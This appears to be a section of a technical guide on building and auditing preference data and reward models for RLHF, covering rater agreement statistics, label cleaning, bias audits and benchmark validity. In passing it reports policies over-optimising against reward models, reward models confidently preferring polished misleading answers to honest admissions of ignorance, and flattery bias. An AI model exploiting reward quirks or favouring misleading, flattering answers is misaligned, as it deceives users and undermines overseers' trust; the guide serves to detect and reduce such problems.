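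The assumption of independent errors does fit one result fairly well. When Stiennon and colleagues replaced single labels with the majority choice of three raters, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%, close to the 78% the formula predicts. A collector can therefore raise the ceiling by having three people label each test comparison. If each is right 84% of the time, their majority is right 93% of the time.

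### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters can agree often just because both usually give the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, A, with the agreement expected by chance, A_e:

$$\kappa=\frac{A-A_e}{1-A_e}$$

In this invented example, two raters compare responses from a new and an old policy on 100 prompts.

| | Rater 2 picks new | Rater 2 picks old | Total |
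|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 picks new | 68 | 14 | 82 |
| Rater 1 picks old | 13 | 5 | 18 |
| Total | 81 | 19 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 73 prompts. If each preferred the new policy just as often, but on randomly chosen prompts, they would agree on 0.82 × 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.19, or about 70%. Kappa is therefore only 0.10. Both raters usually prefer the new policy, but they agree only slightly more than chance on which prompts are the exceptions.

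If the collector instead records the same choices as "left" and "right", with the sides randomised, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is about 0.46. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, so a kappa means little unless the collector reports the categories used to calculate it.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to more raters, graded scales and missing answers. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) uses it to compare an AI judge with people. The researchers left out one human rater at a time, then measured how well that rater and the judge each agreed with the remaining raters. Both were compared with the same ratings, so a difference in agreement couldn't come from one having harder items. A collector can test a reward model the same way.

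### Known answers and repeated comparisons

Raters can agree and still be wrong, so the collector also needs comparisons with known answers. For *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following, raters had to answer at least nine of ten easy comparisons correctly before they could start. A rater who guesses has about a 1% chance of passing such a test, compared with 38% for a rater who is right 80% of the time and 91% for one who is right 95% of the time. Even after this screening, raters agreed with the others only 67% of the time on the real comparisons. Easy comparisons identify careless raters but are little help in predicting who can judge difficult responses.

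Harder test items can come from comparisons on which all raters agree. *RMB* (2024) built a "golden set" this way, using three annotators. If three raters are each right 84% of the time and err independently, they will agree on about 60% of comparisons, and 99% of those answers will be correct. But any mistake that all three share will also enter the set as a correct answer.

Some items with known answers should therefore test for a mistake that raters may share. Bai and colleagues report that crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work. To test for this, a collector could pair a sound answer that has no links with a worse one that cites a dead page, and mix such pairs into the raters' ordinary work.

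Repeated comparisons help to separate random error from stable differences between raters. Suppose raters give the same answer as before 90% of the time, but agree with one another only 70% of the time. If each rater has a stable preference and sometimes departs from it at random, the share of comparisons on which two raters' stable preferences match is

$$\frac{A_{\text{between}}+A_{\text{self}}-1}{2A_{\text{self}}-1}=\frac{0.7+0.9-1}{0.8}=75\%$$

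The raters therefore really differ on a quarter of the comparisons. If both rates were 70%, random error alone could explain the disagreement. The collector should leave several days between repeats, because raters who remember their earlier answers will seem more consistent than they are.

### Mistakes and differences in taste

Stable differences between raters need an explanation before anyone treats them as errors. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted disagreements in human preference data into ten categories in *Diverging Preferences*. Most disagreements came from causes such as an underspecified task or the style of the response. They conclude that reward models should not follow the standard Bradley–Terry approach of treating all disagreement as simple noise.

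*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, groups the causes of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators, and notes that they can interact. For example, an ambiguous sentence may divide people by age or culture. More labels from the same people would measure such a split more precisely but would not remove it.

The wording of the task is the easiest cause of disagreement to test. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.7% of the time when they gave one overall preference. Agreement rose to 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when researchers asked about the two separately. Some of the original disagreement was probably about how to weigh the two qualities. With separate questions, the developer decides how to weigh them and can do so openly.

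### Removing or reversing suspect labels

Cleaning preference data can be worthwhile, since Skywork AI gained nothing from adding millions of unchecked comparisons. A common approach is to train a reward model on part of the data and look for labels in the rest that contradict its predictions. The model must not be trained on the labels it is used to check, because it could memorise them.

A disagreement between a rater and the reward model is weaker evidence of a mistake than it might seem. Suppose a rater who is right 84% of the time chooses B, while the reward model favours A.

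| Reward model's probability that A is really better | Chance that the rater's label is wrong |
|---|---|
| 70% | 31% |
| 90% | 63% |
| 99% | 95% |

Reversing every label that contradicts a reward model's 90%-confident prediction would introduce a new error more than a third of the time. This estimate assumes that the model's confidence is justified, which is least likely on unfamiliar topics. Dropping the labels is safer, but it also removes the examples that could have corrected the model. A collector should therefore have an expert check a sample of the suspect labels before changing any in bulk.

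Removing raters who often disagree with others may achieve little. Stiennon and colleagues tried excluding workers with lower agreement rates and found that it did not help.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, reversed labels for a different reason. In public data from Arena, they found that users tended to vote against refusals, even when the other response was toxic. They trained one reward model on the original labels and others on data in which they had reversed up to 1,000 labels where this pattern was strongest. On the safety part of RewardBench 2, where random guessing would be right 25% of the time, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. They found no significant loss in other areas.

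Many users may have wanted the response they voted for, so these labels were probably not mistakes. Reversing them replaced the users' preference with a safety policy. A developer may have good reasons to do that, but should record it as a policy choice rather than as noise removal.

The same method can delete harmless minority preferences. On the Community Alignment dataset, Movva and colleagues found that using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered a response's chance of winning by 48 percentage points. They also estimated that 18% of raters preferred paragraphs. If those raters always chose paragraphs and everyone else always chose bullet points, the Bradley–Terry model would give bullet points a reward advantage of 1.5. A filter that removed the minority's choices as errors would make the raters look unanimous, and training would keep increasing that advantage.

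Before deleting any labels, the collector should check whether the suspect ones come mainly from a few raters or from one group. If those raters correctly answer items with known answers and make the same choices when shown a comparison again, they probably have a different preference, and their labels should stay.

### What the data reward

A reward model can learn raters' biases even when the labels record their choices accurately. Lambert lists biases to look for, including preferences for long answers, particular formatting, flattery and a good opening. He considers the biases toward length and formatting easier to detect and reduce than the bias toward flattery.

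A collector can test for a known bias by checking how often the longer response wins. Movva and colleagues developed a way to find patterns that nobody thought to look for:

1. Convert both responses into embeddings and subtract one from the other.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each difference using a few features from a list of 32.
3. Have a language model name each feature from examples, then check the name on other pairs.
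4. Estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, while holding the difference in length constant.

The first three steps don't use labels, so a collector can run them before paying raters to see whether the responses differ in ways worth asking about.

The next table gives some of the results. HH-RLHF is the public dataset from Bai and colleagues' project.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in chance of winning, in percentage points |
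|---|---|---|
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Helps with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

Arena and HH-RLHF reward opposite behaviour on harmful requests, so merging them may cancel out part of each. Raters also marked down responses that mentioned sustainability, although most of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues found that the topic was usually irrelevant to the prompts, so the raters were apparently penalising digressions. A reward model could instead learn to penalise sustainability itself, and then mark down good answers to questions about the environment.

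The features captured about two thirds of a fine-tuned reward model's advantage over chance, so an audit can miss much of what the data reward. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers because embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness. The method may also miss flattery, because it embeds only the responses, and whether a response flatters depends on the user's opinion. A more direct test is to have the reward model score the same response after two versions of a prompt in which the user holds opposite opinions. A large change in score on a factual question would suggest a bias towards agreement.

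*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) instead compresses a preference dataset into a short list of written principles, which can reveal raters' biases. In Movva and colleagues' own comparison, their method found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences and detected the votes against refusals, which Inverse Constitutional AI missed. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) applies the idea to the reward model itself and identifies features that raise or lower its scores. This second check is useful because training may strengthen a pattern that was weak in the data.

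### Testing the reward model on the current policy

The main test set should contain new comparisons of the current policy's responses. Ouyang and colleagues divided their data by customer, so that no customer had prompts in both the training and test sets. A random split would have let near-copies of a customer's prompts into both.

Reward models need a calibration check as well as an accuracy check, because policy training uses the size of the scores as well as their order. A collector can group test comparisons by score gap and check whether raters prefer the higher-scored response as often as the gap predicts, which is about 73% of the time for a gap of 1. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, but less so at the high scores that policy training aims for.

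Reinforcement learning also depends partly on how much a reward model's scores vary across the policy's responses to a prompt, according to research that Malik and colleagues cite. A reward model that ranks responses correctly but scores them almost equally gives the policy little to learn from.

The test labels should not all come from the raters who supplied the training data. Ziegler and colleagues called that practice "perilous", because it shows only that the model has fitted those raters' judgements, and the policy may be exploiting quirks in how they label. In one of Bai and colleagues' independent tests, the reward model chose correctly 86% of the time, but it was very confident in three of its mistakes. In each, it preferred a polished, misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, it preferred a faulty explanation of American presidential elections that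 claimed to come from a Google search.

Best-of-n sampling is an inexpensive way to test the reward model before training a policy with it. For each new prompt, the developer draws 16 responses from a policy and has the reward model pick one. Experts then compare that choice with a separate random response from the same policy, without knowing which is which. They will prefer the reward model's choice half the time if the model is useless. If it is perfect, its choice will be better 16 times out of 17, and experts who are right 84% of the time will prefer it about 80% of the time.

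The developer should repeat the test with different values of n. If experts prefer the best of 16 to a random response 70% of the time but the best of 256 only 60% of the time, selecting from 256 responses over-optimises against the reward model. With 400 comparisons at each value of n, each rate has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, so a 10-point difference would be unlikely to arise by chance.

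### What benchmark scores predict

Public benchmarks take very little compute to run. The first widely used one, *RewardBench* (2024), covers chat, reasoning and safety. However, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top reward models, policies trained with the higher-scoring ones on RewardBench tended to perform worse.

Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to be harder than the first RewardBench. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one correct response and three incorrect ones, and about 70% are previously unreleased messages from real users. One part uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, to check that the reward model doesn't strongly favour one of them. Researchers still use the benchmark, for example in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026).

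Scores on RewardBench 2 predict well how a reward model performs in best-of-n sampling. Across 113 reward models, the scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the response each model picked out of 16. Malik and colleagues used a fairly weak policy to write the responses, because stronger policies' responses varied too little in quality to tell the reward models apart. The correlation may therefore be lower for a developer with a strong policy.

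The benchmark is a much poorer guide to how well a reward model works in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues report results for 17 reward models, three of which were made deliberately bad by training on reversed labels. Without those three, the correlation between benchmark score and the score of the policy trained with PPO is about −0.72. With them, it is about 0.72.

That reversal arises mainly because the most accurate reward models were Llama-based and did poorly with a Tulu policy, not because accuracy is harmful. Among the reward models that matched the policy, benchmark scores could be used to identify the broken ones but not to rank the rest. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern on other benchmarks, including RM-Bench and the first RewardBench.

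Building the reward model from the same starting model as the policy has a drawback too. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favoured responses from their own base model or its relatives on 977 prompts. Such a reward model may therefore overrate the policy it trains, which is another reason to have people check the result.

Averages can also hide a serious weakness. Gehrmann cites evidence that pessimistic summaries of a reward model's results predict the trained policy's performance better than averages do. He also notes that benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 don't test whether scores are calibrated. A developer should use these benchmarks to reject reward models that fail badly in an important area, then choose among the rest with a short training run and fresh human comparisons.

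### Warning signs and likely causes

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agree with one another but fail items with known answers | A shared bias or missing knowledge | Provide better evidence or ask specialists |
| Raters repeat their own answers but disagree with one another | Different tastes or readings of the question | Ask for reasons and try separate questions |
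| Raters often contradict their earlier answers | Near-ties, fatigue or careless work | Compare results by difficulty and time of day |
| Suspect labels come mostly from a few raters | Carelessness or a minority preference | Check those raters' known and repeated items |
| Length or formatting predicts most choices | Raters use style as a shortcut, or good answers happen to share it | Collect pairs matched for length and format |
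| The reward model's accuracy exceeds the estimated ceiling | Leaked test data or shared errors | Split the data by user and test on independent expert labels |
| Accuracy is high on old responses and low on the current policy's | Distribution shift, or closer pairs | Compare pairs of similar difficulty, then collect a new round |
| Experts like best-of-n choices less as n grows | Over-optimisation | Label the highest-scoring responses and retrain |
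| A high benchmark score but a weak trained policy | A different starting model or different prompts | Apply the same recipe to the developer's own model |
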